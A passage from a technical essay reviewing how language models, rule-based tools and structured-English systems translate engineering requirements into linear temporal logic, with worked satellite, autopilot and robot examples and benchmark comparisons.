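One requirement shows what the dictionary contributes. Requirement 39 applies when a satellite is in inertial navigation mode, in which it works out its position from its own motion sensors. If the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds, the navigation computer must immediately start switching to the star tracker. From the project's interface table and the dictionary, AeroReq2LTL obtained these links:

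| Phrase in the requirement | Atomic proposition |
|---|---|
| in inertial navigation mode | subMode = INM |
| the BeiDou signal is unavailable | flagBD = FALSE |
| for more than 12.8 s | deTCount > 12.8 |
| the switch to the star tracker | flagSTS = TRUE |

The language model put these into a template for responses to a condition, and the fixed rules produced this formula:

G ((subMode = INM ∧ flagBD = FALSE ∧ deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)

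Ma and colleagues contrast this with the kind of formula that an existing tool, NL2SPEC, produces: G ((a ∧ b) → F c). This formula is too loose because it omits the 12.8 seconds and because F ("eventually") sets no deadline for the switch.

LTL has no clock, so the usable formula depends on a timer that the software already keeps. A translator could not work out from general knowledge of satellites that this timer is called deTCount. The name is in one table of one document, where a program can read it.

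The formula still relies on facts that it doesn't contain. One is that deTCount measures the current loss of signal and returns to zero when the signal comes back. If the timer kept the total from earlier interruptions, the formula would be too strict, because it would require a switch after a momentary loss. If the timer stuck at zero, a satellite that never switched would satisfy the formula. The term flagSTS raises the same question as Three Mile Island, which is whether a signal reports a command or its result. Ma and colleagues describe flagSTS as the status of the star tracker. If it is TRUE as soon as the computer sends the command, the formula doesn't guarantee that the star tracker works. If it becomes TRUE only when the star tracker is ready, the requirement that it be TRUE at the same moment may be impossible to meet. Someone would have to ask an engineer on the project, who could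 answer quickly.

### An inequality that points both ways

A mistake in the dictionary is worse than a mistake in a single translation, because it affects every requirement that uses the entry. Ma and colleagues' paper contains an example. One condition in the satellite documents is that the rotation rates on all axes have stayed below 0.15° per second continuously for 44.8 seconds, meaning the satellite has stopped tumbling. The dictionary replaces this phrase with a comparison on a variable called dwCount. The comparison is dwCount > 44.8s in the paper's text, but dwCount <= 44.8s in the figure that illustrates the dictionary.

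The versions in the text and the figure can't both be right. If dwCount measures how long the satellite has been steady, the text's version is correct, except possibly at the moment when the count reaches 44.8, and the figure's version is backwards. The figure's condition is true while the satellite is still tumbling and the count is 0, and becomes false once the satellite has been steady for long enough. Software that implemented it could leave its stabilising mode while the satellite was still tumbling.

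The figure is probably a slip. But if such an entry got into a working dictionary, the later stages would copy it. The formulas would all be grammatical and agree with each other, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

A translator could also get the units wrong. The paper's example module runs once every 128 milliseconds, so 44.8 seconds is exactly 350 cycles. If dwCount counted cycles instead of seconds, dwCount > 44.8 would become true after 45 cycles, which is less than 6 seconds. The interface table should give the unit, which can't be worked out from general knowledge.

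Catching the reversed sign requires only understanding ordinary English and briefly considering what happens when the count is zero. A rule-based tool with a dictionary can't do either, but a careful reviewer can. A reviewer could still miss the error, as the people who prepared the paper presumably did when they read the figure.

Other entries might contain less obvious errors. The figure also links both "the sun is detected" and "sunlight is not available" to the variable flagSP, with TRUE for one and FALSE for the other. These phrases aren't quite opposites, because a tumbling satellite can be in full sunlight while its sensor faces away from the Sun. Sun-search software presumably exists partly to handle this situation. The entry is fine if the engineers use both phrases for the sensor reading, which they may well do.

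But the entry skips a step, because this dictionary connects phrases to program variables, while Jackson's designations connect terms to things in the world. Zave summarizes the framework she developed with Jackson by saying that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". A formula about flagSP describes the machine, and it describes the Sun only if flagSP is TRUE exactly when the Sun is in view. Somebody has to state that environment assumption separately.

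### What the dictionary and the templates contributed

Ma and colleagues tested AeroReq2LTL with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. They also removed the dictionary and the templates in turn, and tried direct prompting, simply asking GPT-4o for a translation.

| Method, with GPT-4o | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AeroReq2LTL | 67 | 9 | 85% | 88% |
| Without the dictionary | 53 | 23 | 69% | 70% |
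| Without the templates | 41 | 35 | 52% | 54% |
| Direct prompting | 27 | 49 | 35% | 36% |

Precision is the share of a system's formulas that are correct, and recall is the share of the translatable requirements that it translated correctly. The full system produced 67 correct formulas, 9 wrong ones and 3 for the summaries that had nothing to translate. Its precision is 67/79, or 85%, and its recall is 67/76, or 88%.

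AeroReq2LTL wrote a formula for every sentence it received, including the three for which it should have written none. NL2SPEC got only 46 of the 76 right with GPT-4o, but it wrote no formula for those three.

Without the dictionary, the system produced 14 fewer correct formulas, and it confused variables with similar names or broke long technical phrases into meaningless pieces. Without the templates, it produced 26 fewer, mostly because it omitted conditions or misplaced temporal operators. These losses add up to 40, which equals the gap between the full system and direct prompting. A total close to the gap would make sense if the dictionary and templates mostly help with different requirements, although the exact match is probably luck.

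So combining the terms correctly was harder than identifying them. An earlier paper with the same first author, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025), supports this. The researchers gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. The model identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions but got only 49 of the 112 formulas (44%) right. When the researchers made it break each requirement into a tree of nested parts and used fixed rules to assemble the formula, 88.4% were right.

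The strongest evidence for the narrow view comes from GPT-3.5, the weaker model. With the dictionary and the templates, it got 59 of the 67 requirements right, compared with 12 on its own. That is more than twice as many as GPT-4o got right by direct prompting. If broad knowledge had been the main thing missing, GPT-4o should have done better. Its errors came largely from not having a list of variable names and not filling in every slot.

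This result supports only a limited conclusion. Engineers with wide experience of spacecraft corrected the dictionary, so people did much of the hard thinking before the test began. A general language model did the rewriting, and GPT-3.5 is still a general model, so the experiment never tested a narrow translator from start to finish. All the requirements came from one document in one family of projects. Nine of the 76 formulas, nearly one in eight, were wrong, and nothing marked which ones, so an engineer would still have to read them all.

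The comparison with direct prompting is also somewhat unfair. The graders didn't require the dictionary's variable names, but Ma and colleagues explain that the competing methods treated each requirement as isolated text, so their models couldn't use the interface tables. The models in the paper are also too old to show whether this kind of document still requires the engineers' corrections. The obvious experiment is to give a current model all 38 pages, including the tables, with no dictionary or templates. If it did as well as AeroReq2LTL, the corrections would be unnecessary.

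### Matching words to a fixed list

A much smaller model can do the matching if somebody supplies the list of terms. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) trains a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to match phrases to a system's vocabulary. The model first picks the action, such as "deliver", then picks from the objects that fit that action. The paper tests it on commands for traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse.

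Unlike GPT-4o, the small model identified the actions perfectly in all three fields. It was also better at identifying warehouse objects, scoring 94.2 to GPT-4o's 70.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. People might write "bookbag" for a warehouse item that the system lists as "backpack". GPT-4o was better at identifying objects in search and rescue, scoring 95.1 to the small model's 91.1.

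Matching also made a large difference in these experiments. An older system called Lang2LTL got the logical structure of every warehouse command right, but only 38.8% of its formulas were still right when the graders also checked the terms. GinSign reached 95.0%. In the satellite results, by contrast, structure caused more errors than terms, probably because the satellite requirements contain nested conditions and leave much of the timing implicit, while the warehouse commands are short and regular.

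The small model's advantage depends on familiar vocabulary. When English and colleagues tested it on warehouse objects left out of its training, its score fell to 66.7. Knowing that a bookbag is a backpack is a small piece of general knowledge, and a model trained on a narrow vocabulary has to learn each such piece separately.

Newer general models are better at this, but they still do worse on local names. Petrovic and Knoll (2026), in *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs*, asked GPT-5 to match events in car requirements to signals, after a search program narrowed the candidates. With signals from VSS, a public naming standard, GPT-5 was right every time with 20 signals and about 90% of the time with 50. With signals specific to one vehicle's internal network, it was right 90% of the time with 20 signals and 80% with 50. Qwen3.5, which a car company can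 run on its own computers, was right about 90% of the time on the public names and had more trouble with the vehicle's own.

All of these systems assume that the list contains the right term. Zhang, Daireaux and Alyaev (2026), drawing partly on their experience with drilling software, write in *Before Blaming the LLM, Diagnose the Workflow* that when the right term is missing, the model can pick the nearest available one. The result then passes every grammar and vocabulary check but means something else. They recommend that systems report missing terms so that an expert can decide whether to add them.

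To report that a term is missing from its vocabulary, a system has to recognise that the nearest available term is wrong, so it must understand the sentence independently of that vocabulary. If an airline's vocabulary has a term for trips but not for flights, a program can easily read the flight in "passengers on a cancelled flight get a refund" as a trip that never took place. To reject that reading, the program needs some idea of what the passengers paid for.

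## Settling what the sentences mean

The classic argument that a translator needs general knowledge was about translating Russian and English, not translating into logic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) describes a child, Little John, who looks for a toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

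In Bar-Hillel's example "The box was in the pen," which is about a child's toy box, "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers pick the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could do the same.

Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, proposed in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their knowledge of the world to those words. A program that only associates pens with inkstands will translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but incorrectly in "The inkstand was in the pen," where it means an enclosure.

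Colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this a demand for a "universal encyclopedia" and dismissed it, because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the same ones in the same circumstances.

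Bar-Hillel accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific texts, but as long as they occurred at all, a person would have to correct the machine's output. So he thought that translation takes broad knowledge and that engineers should build narrow tools and have people correct the results.

He also saw a danger in specialised glossaries. A Russian word in a chemistry paper nearly always has one English rendering, so a glossary will use that rendering in the exceptional cases too. The resulting translation is wrong but makes sense, so the person correcting it has no chance to notice the error. The satellite dictionary could introduce errors that go unnoticed for the same reason.

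### From pens to pronouns

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, published a similar puzzle in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. According to NYU's *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, Winograd pointed out that a translator into French would have to work out who "they" are, because French has masculine and feminine forms of the word.

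A formula has no pronouns, so a translator has to work out what each pronoun in a requirement refers to. In "The controller shall disconnect the heater if it overheats", "it" refers to the heater, but if the ending is changed to "if it loses the temperature signal", "it" refers to the controller. Grammar alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the translator has to know what heaters and controllers do.

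Hector Levesque later turned such pairs into a test for AI, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Random guessing gets half the answers right. The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58%, according to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. By the end of 2019, a language model had scored above 90%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), written partly by people who had helped create the test, concluded that solving it doesn't show common sense. Later results gave some reason for caution. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded the sentences of a larger test of this kind, and every model tested did worse on the new versions. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78% to 70%. These models are now old, and current ones resolve such sentences routinely.

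So Bar-Hillel was wrong that no program could do this, but the knowledge he described still seems necessary. The programs that succeeded had learned from huge amounts of general text, which is the nearest thing anyone has built to his universal encyclopedia. Specialised training can also help. In the 2025 studies of word senses that *Inspicio* (2026) reviews, a medium-sized language model trained for the task could beat much larger ones without that training, but it too had started out as a general model.

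This is good evidence that reading ordinary English takes broad knowledge. It is weaker evidence about requirements, because many requirements have several sensible readings, whereas "The box was in the pen" has only one in its story.

### Two ways to remove duplicates

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The instruction is ambiguous because "duplicate" can mean an extra copy or any item that has a copy.

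Lahiri reports that a language model will typically write a program for the first reading. This is a sensible guess, and context often confirms it. For example, anyone who knows what a mailing list is for will keep one copy of each address. But if the items are ballots and someone has voted twice, the rules might require discarding both, and a translator would have to see the rules to know.

Lahiri settles the matter with two conditions that amount to this formula for the second reading:

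∀x (x ∈ result ↔ x occurs exactly once in the input)

The symbol ∈ means "is in", and ↔ means "if and only if". The formula rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], but it is still too loose because it determines only which numbers appear in the result, not their order or how often each appears. For example, [4, 3, 3, 1] satisfies it, so a program meant to remove duplicates could add one and still pass.

### Where the brackets go

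Other gaps concern scope, meaning how much of the sentence a word applies to. Suppose a requirement reads "The pump shall stop if the tank is full and the valve is shut or the motor overheats." English doesn't have brackets, but a formula needs them:

- **G (((full ∧ shut) ∨ hot) → stopped)** stops the pump whenever the motor overheats. The symbol ∨ means "or".
- **G ((full ∧ (shut ∨ hot)) → stopped)** lets an overheating motor run on as long as the tank isn't full.

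A program that uses only grammar can find both readings but can't choose between them. Someone who knows what heat does to motors will choose the first at once. The choice depends almost entirely on general knowledge, and an engineer might be irritated to be asked which reading was meant.

### As soon as possible

Timing is harder. The tests of Req2LTL, the system with which Ma and colleagues broke spacecraft requirements into trees of nested parts, include a requirement about steering. When the control system receives a verified waypoint command, it should "as soon as possible" start adjusting the heading, and ultimately reduce the deviation to less than 2 degrees. The system produced this formula:

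G (command → (F adjusting ∧ F (deviation < 2)))

The experts wanted X instead of the first F:

G (command → (X adjusting ∧ F (deviation < 2)))

The system's version is too loose because it lets the adjustment begin at any later time. Broad knowledge is enough to tell that someone who writes "as soon as possible" wouldn't accept a year's delay, but not that the adjustment should begin at the next time step, as the experts' version requires. That depends on how long a step lasts and whether the hardware can respond within one, so the experts' version could be too strict for slow hardware.

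Both versions also have the weakness that F (deviation < 2) only requires the angle to be small at one moment, so a craft that swings past the correct heading still satisfies it.

A fixed default wouldn't solve the problem either. Another requirement in the study says that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four kinds of computation. GPT-4o left out F, which meant the output had to be set immediately. This time the experts wanted F, because the system may need time to determine which computation is appropriate.

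### Conditions nobody wrote down

Often the sentence is clear but incomplete. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people to write small programs with ChatGPT. One task was to suggest meeting times that respect "typical working hours" and don't clash with existing events. The description doesn't specify the hours, how far apart the suggested times should be, or whether a meeting may run past the end of the day.

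A third of the participants began prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template, which also covered what must always hold, what must never happen, what to do in unusual cases and how to choose between equally good results. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

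Without a template, programs failed 21.5 tests on average. The short template reduced this to 19.7, and the longer one to 11.4. People who wrote no specification overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points, so they mostly hadn't noticed what was missing.

The participants received no further information about the tasks, so whatever they added came from their own knowledge. A form was enough to draw out much of it. This supports the narrow approach, because the form contained no knowledge of meetings.

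Two features of the study call for caution. The researchers based the hidden tests partly on their view of which rules were plausible, so a participant who made a different but reasonable choice would fail some of them. The longer template also included questions about the same kinds of condition that the tests covered. Even with that template, only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

### Asking the author to write structured English

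The person who writes a requirement knows best what it means, so one solution is to have them write it in a form that has only one meaning. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does this with a structured English called FRETish. A FRETish requirement has up to six fields, and fixed rules turn them into LTL.

Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use an example from a set of aviation requirements by Lockheed Martin. If the sensors exceed their limits while the pilot is not in control and the autopilot is working without failures, the system "shall latch an autopilot pullup", meaning that it makes the aircraft climb. They give a plausible FRETish version, which fills the fields like this:

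| Field | What the author states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the requirement applies | while !standby & support & !fail |
| Condition | What triggers the response | upon limit |
| Component | Which part of the system must respond | the autopilot |
| Shall | A fixed word | shall |
| Timing | How soon the response must come | at next point |
| Response | What must then be true | pullup |

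The sign ! means "not". The author chooses most of the other words from a short list. "Upon limit" triggers a response when the sensors first exceed their limits, while "whenever limit" triggers one at every moment when they exceed them. With "whenever", the formula is roughly this:

G ((¬standby ∧ support ∧ ¬fail ∧ limit) → X pullup)

Suppose the sensors are over their limits at steps 1, 2 and 3. With "upon", the aircraft must be pulling up at step 2 and may stop after that. With "whenever", it must be pulling up at steps 2, 3 and 4.

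Neither version fully captures "latch", which engineers normally use for a signal that stays on until something resets it. A writer who means this has to choose a different timing and decide what ends the climb. Mendoza and colleagues therefore treat the phrase as ambiguous about both when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts.

FRET itself needs no knowledge of aircraft, but the people writing requirements in it have to learn exactly what each option means. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory, so they can complete a requirement without thinking about timing.

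Detailed requirements may be worth formalising. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, compare the lengths of formal and ordinary descriptions. Let σ be the number of bits of information a description must convey for the result to be acceptable, and let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to describe a specialised subject in an all-purpose language. An ordinary description then needs at least σ + Δ bits. A formal description always includes every detail, so its length doesn't depend on how many of the details matter. An ordinary description is therefore much shorter than a formal one for "write a poem", where σ is small, but can be longer for an autopilot. The comparison ignores the time it takes to learn the formal language, which for many writers would be most of the effort.

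### Letting a program fill the gaps

In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1978), Balzer, Goldman and Wile proposed a different division of labour, in which people would write partial descriptions and a program would use context to complete them. They built a prototype that did this for a few examples.

Req2LTL uses language models to translate requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL). Its requirements came from a spacecraft's sun-search controller and propulsion system. Almost two thirds of them contained at least two layers of nested conditions, compared with a tenth of the requirements in academic tests. Two experts from a team of five independently wrote formulas for each requirement, the experts discussed any differences, and a senior engineer reviewed the result. The study excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", because LTL has no clock.

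GPT-4o's errors with direct prompting were mostly misread timing and lost nesting. Req2LTL eliminated these by using a tree and fixed rules to handle the logic. Ma and colleagues attribute all 13 of its remaining errors to sentences that were ambiguous or left something out.

Engineers corrected all 13 within 10 minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. That is encouraging, but the experts had already found the wrong formulas by comparing every formula with a reference, and engineers on a new project wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

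At least one of the references is itself doubtful. It is for a requirement on a navigation system that computes angles from two motion-sensing modules. The angle must be a weighted average of the two, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o translated this as follows:

G ((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

Ma and colleagues count this as wrong and give a version with "until":

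G (dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

But U requires its right-hand side to become true at some point. The experts' formula therefore rules out a mission in which both modules keep working and the GPS signal never returns, although nothing in the sentence does. GPT-4o's formula allows such a mission and seems closer to what the author wrote. The usual fix is to add "or the average holds forever", as another example in the same paper does.

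If other references contain the same slip, the study understates how well GPT-4o did without help. Several experts who knew the field made the slip because they missed a property of one logical operator, which has nothing to do with spacecraft.

### Showing the author examples

A tool can also find several readings and leave the choice to the author. Finding them doesn't always take broad knowledge. *Structural Ambiguity Aware Translation from Natural Language* (2026) describes a grammar-based parser that keeps several plausible analyses of a sentence, builds a formula from each, and ranks the formulas by plausibility. A parser like this could find both readings of the pump requirement.

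But people who can't write formulas can't easily choose between them. ARTEMIS, built by Mendoza and colleagues, shows them examples of behaviour instead. A language model first splits the requirement into parts and proposes several FRETish versions of each, and the user confirms that the split hasn't lost anything. Fixed rules then translate each version into a formula, and the user accepts or rejects short runs of the system being specified.

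To separate two formulas Φ₁ and Φ₂, a model checker can search for a run that satisfies this:

(Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂) ∨ (¬Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

One formula allows such a run and the other forbids it, so either answer eliminates a candidate. An older system, LTLTalk, works this way and can need up to n − 1 questions for n candidates. ARTEMIS instead looks for a run that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so each answer eliminates about half of them and the number of questions grows only with log₂ n. In the autopilot example, ARTEMIS narrowed nine candidates for "shall latch an autopilot pullup" to one with three questions, each about a run showing only whether the aircraft was pulling up.

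Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from five collections, including one for a medical ventilator and one for robots in the nuclear industry. They counted a requirement as a success if at least one of ten proposed formulas matched a reading that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best earlier method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. Gemini found no plausible formula for 14% of the requirements, even with up to 1,000 attempts at each.

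If each question halves the candidates, narrowing 1,000 to one takes about ten questions. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 for any requirement, compared with 93 for LTLTalk. In these tests, a program answered the questions according to an expert's formula, and the researchers made sure that the candidates always included a correct formula. In practice, people will sometimes misjudge a run, and the list will sometimes contain no correct formula.

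Such examples could have exposed the problem with "until". An engineer shown a run in which both modules work forever and GPS never returns would presumably accept it, which would eliminate the experts' formula. But the tool can only show runs on which its candidates differ, so if every candidate omits the same condition, no run will reveal the omission. The method therefore works much better for gaps in word sense, scope and timing than for omitted conditions, for which the longer template in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment was more useful.

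### What only the author can settle

Mendoza and colleagues asked three experts to list every other reasonable interpretation of each requirement in three sets that engineers had already written in FRETish. One ventilator requirement had 64 plausible formulas. Experts in the field wrote that list, so more knowledge of ventilators would probably not have reduced it to one.

It also changes what the accuracy figures mean. If a system's formula matches any of the 64, an expert would accept it as a reading of the sentence, but the sentence's author may have meant one of the other 63.

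Wagner and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a speaker leaves something out, and any of them could explain why "remove duplicates" doesn't specify the order of the list. The writer of the requirement may expect the original order and think it too obvious to mention. They may have no view yet, and discover one only when they see the numbers rearranged. They may be leaving the decision to the programmer's judgement, or they may not care about the order.

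General knowledge is enough in the first case and useful in the third. In the second, the author hasn't formed an answer yet, so nobody can look it up, and showing the author an example is probably the quickest way to get one. If the author doesn't care about the order, the formula should leave it open, because requiring the original order would be too strict. The sentence is the same in all four cases, so a translator with broad knowledge can estimate which case is most likely, but only the author can confirm it.

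Asking about everything would exhaust the author, so a tool also has to choose its questions. Lahiri recommends asking where different models would write programs that behave differently, and his system, TiCoder, looks for such disagreements. This is sensible, but agreement between models is weak evidence that a sentence is clear. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell apart the senses of "may" and "must". The larger models did much better when they saw more of the conversation. Without that context, they tended to choose the more common sense.

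Requirements use "may" for both permission and possibility. "The pump may stop during a restart" could allow the pump to stop, which loosens the specification. It could also warn that the pump might stop, an environment assumption that the rest of the system has to handle. If a model reads the sentence as permission on every attempt, its formulas will all match, so the tool won't prompt the author to consider the other reading.

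## Writing the formula with rule-based, small and general systems

After the author has answered every question about meaning and somebody has fixed the list of terms, the translator still has to choose the operators and place the brackets correctly. This should be the narrowest step, since the formula will contain only the listed terms and a few logical symbols.

### Eight patterns

In practice, engineers use only a small part of the logic. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, sorted 555 specifications that people had written for model checkers and similar tools, on subjects from avionics to databases. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted one of eight patterns, and three patterns made up about 80% of the collection:

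- **Response** (245 specifications): G (P → F S). Whenever P happens, S happens then or later.
- **Universality** (119): G P. P always holds.
- **Absence** (85): G ¬P. P never holds.

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of a run in which it applies. A scope can be the whole run, the part before some event, the part after it, the part between two events, or the part from one event until another that may never come. Eight patterns and five scopes give 40 combinations, and Dwyer and colleagues supply ready-made formulas for them. For "S must come before P, between Q and R", the formula is this:

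G ((Q ∧ F R) → (¬P U (S ∨ R)))

Suppose that between switching on and switching off, a motor may not start before its brake releases. Filling the four slots gives G ((on ∧ F off) → (¬start U (release ∨ off))). Few engineers would write this formula correctly from scratch, but filling the slots is easy. Dwyer and colleagues give a more complex example, a rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call and the opening of the doors there, which takes five nested U operators.

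The survey has some weaknesses. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, although those written by outsiders fitted the patterns more often. About ten specifications were plainly wrong as written, and the researchers counted these as matches when they could tell what the writer had meant. The survey also leaves out requirements that nobody had managed to put into a formal language.

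The survey shows that the range of target formulas is narrow, but someone still has to recognise whether an English sentence expresses a response or an absence, which Dwyer and colleagues did by hand.

### Rules for English grammar

Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014), in *ARSENAL*, wrote a program to do the recognising. One of their requirements concerns an incubator for infants. If the status of the lower desired temperature is invalid, the controller must set a failure flag. ARSENAL first joins each technical name into a single word, using a list of the project's terms. A general-purpose parser then works out the grammar, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Hand-written rules turn the grammatical relations into logical ones, so that "upon", for example, becomes an implication. Finally, more rules write the formula and put G in front of it, unless a word like "initialize"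 suggests otherwise:

G (status = Invalid → failure = TRUE)

The researchers tuned ARSENAL on 112 sentences and tested it on 188 others. It scored 0.63 on a measure that compares the parts of each formula with those of a reference formula and gives partial credit, so the score is not the share of formulas that were right. ARSENAL did nearly as well on the three test collections that had played no part in the tuning as on the fourth. In a case study of a network protocol, a formal methods expert found ARSENAL's model compatible with one he had built by hand, and more detailed.

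ARSENAL's mistakes came from its handling of English, not from ignorance of incubators or railways. It lost the negation in "A Radio Infill Unit shall never initiate a communication session" because its rules treated "never" as a word about time. It had no rule for "anything but". When 40 sentences were reordered from "if A then B" to "B if A", it got only 65% of them right. Each error is easy to fix, but English has a great many such expressions, and a person has to write a rule for each.

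Later tools of this general kind did somewhat better. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that Req2Spec, a language-processing tool, correctly formalized 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch.

### Small models with worked examples

A small language model can already handle "never" and "anything but", though it tends to lack temporal logic. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) adds ordinary software around four models small enough for a company to run on its own computers. One component blocks any output that breaks the grammar of LTL. Another gives the model the sentences most like the new one from a collection of 137 translated examples. A parser reports remaining grammatical errors, and a solver checks for requirements that contradict each other.

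The researchers tested the components on 70 sentences. The table gives the percentage of formulas with the right meaning.

| Model | Alone | With LTL's grammar described and enforced | With similar examples as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5 | 50.0 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4 | 27.1 | 67.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini-4B | 24.2 | 15.7 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 38.5 |

Describing and enforcing the grammar made more of the formulas well-formed but fewer of them correct. Nearly all the improvement came from the examples, which had placeholders such as "atom_1" where a real requirement would name a request or a valve. The examples therefore contained no facts about any subject and could only show the models how English phrases correspond to temporal operators.

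Stored examples could also settle how an ambiguous requirement is read. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" may mean that neither a nor b holds, or that at least one of them does not. Qwen followed whichever reading the stored example used, and its output changed when the researchers changed the example. A company could use such examples to enforce its own conventions.

However, the examples have to be close to the new sentence. On 36 difficult sentences from the NL2SPEC project, the best version of LTLGuard got 75% right. Fifteen of the 36 had the same structure as a stored example, and when the researchers removed those examples, accuracy fell to 50%. On the same 36 sentences, an older system that matches sentences to fixed patterns got one right, and an older small model trained on temporal logic got two right.

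Another result suggests that a model's general knowledge can interfere with the logic. The researchers gave Qwen six sentences that differed only in their subject matter, such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every order is eventually shipped". Without the examples, Qwen wrote G (p → F q) for three of them and G F q for the other three. G F shipped requires shipments to continue forever, even if nobody orders anything, and allows half the orders never to be shipped. With the examples, Qwen translated all six correctly.

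Further training is an alternative to putting examples in the prompt. In *NL2CTL*, Zhao, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained T5-Large, a fairly small language model, on pairs of sentences and formulas to translate requirements into computation tree logic. This logic resembles LTL but can also distinguish what happens in every possible future from what happens in at least one. T5-Large got 46.4% right, while a language model given only a few examples in its prompt got 2%. Few people write this logic, so models in 2024 had probably been trained on little of it.

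The smallest recent system classifies text instead of generating it. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, wanted a translator that could run on a robot without a network connection. They start from a text classifier with 421 million parameters, about a tenth of the size of the smallest model in the table. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", they use it to answer four questions, which are in effect whether the robot must visit a place, which place to visit, whether it must avoid a place, and which place to avoid. A fixed program then converts the answers into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. An expert can take the questions from existing collections of patterns, including the one by Dwyer and colleagues.

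Nested instructions don't fit a fixed list of questions, so a second version builds the formula from the outside in, choosing a symbol for every empty position in each round. For an instruction to stay out of parking lot 2 after being at street 5 until reaching house 4, it produces G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)) in five rounds. The U also requires a robot that has been at street 5 to reach house 4. If the instruction doesn't require this, U makes the formula too strict, as it does in the experts' formula for the navigation angle.

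On three sets of robot instructions, these translators matched or beat the best language models that could run on the same hardware. On the set about a rover in a mine, they made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate model the researchers trained for comparison, and used about a tenth of the time and energy. They also handled terms and temporal patterns that did not appear in their training.

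### General models and 450 formulas

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six general models on 15 requirements from seven real software documents, rather than on short, direct robot instructions. Each model received a prompt with two worked examples and answered five times independently for each requirement, producing 450 formulas in all. The models had to choose the atomic propositions as well as write the formula. The researchers judged every answer by hand and accepted any formula that captured the requirement's meaning, whether or not it matched their own.

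| Model | Share of single answers that were right | Share of requirements with at least one right answer in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.87 |

With only 15 requirements, small differences between models mean little. The right-hand column is less useful than it looks because somebody has to recognise the right answer among the five, so Newcomb and Ochoa think the first column matters most to industry.

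The researchers rated each requirement for difficulty beforehand, but their ratings were a poor guide to how often the answers would be right. They rated requirement 10 as hard, yet all 30 answers to it were right. That requirement, which describes a system that keeps retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, is long but translates easily into → and U. They rated requirement 6 as medium, but only 5 of its 30 answers were right. Requirement 8 had 8 right answers out of 30. Requirements 6 and 8 together produced about 40% of all the wrong formulas.

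### An override that the formula never forbids

Requirement 6 allows an operator to override an automatic setting, except during EMCON and HERO conditions. These are military terms for restrictions on radio emissions, and HERO exists because radio energy can set off munitions. GPT 5-mini wrote this formula, and the other models made similar mistakes:

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

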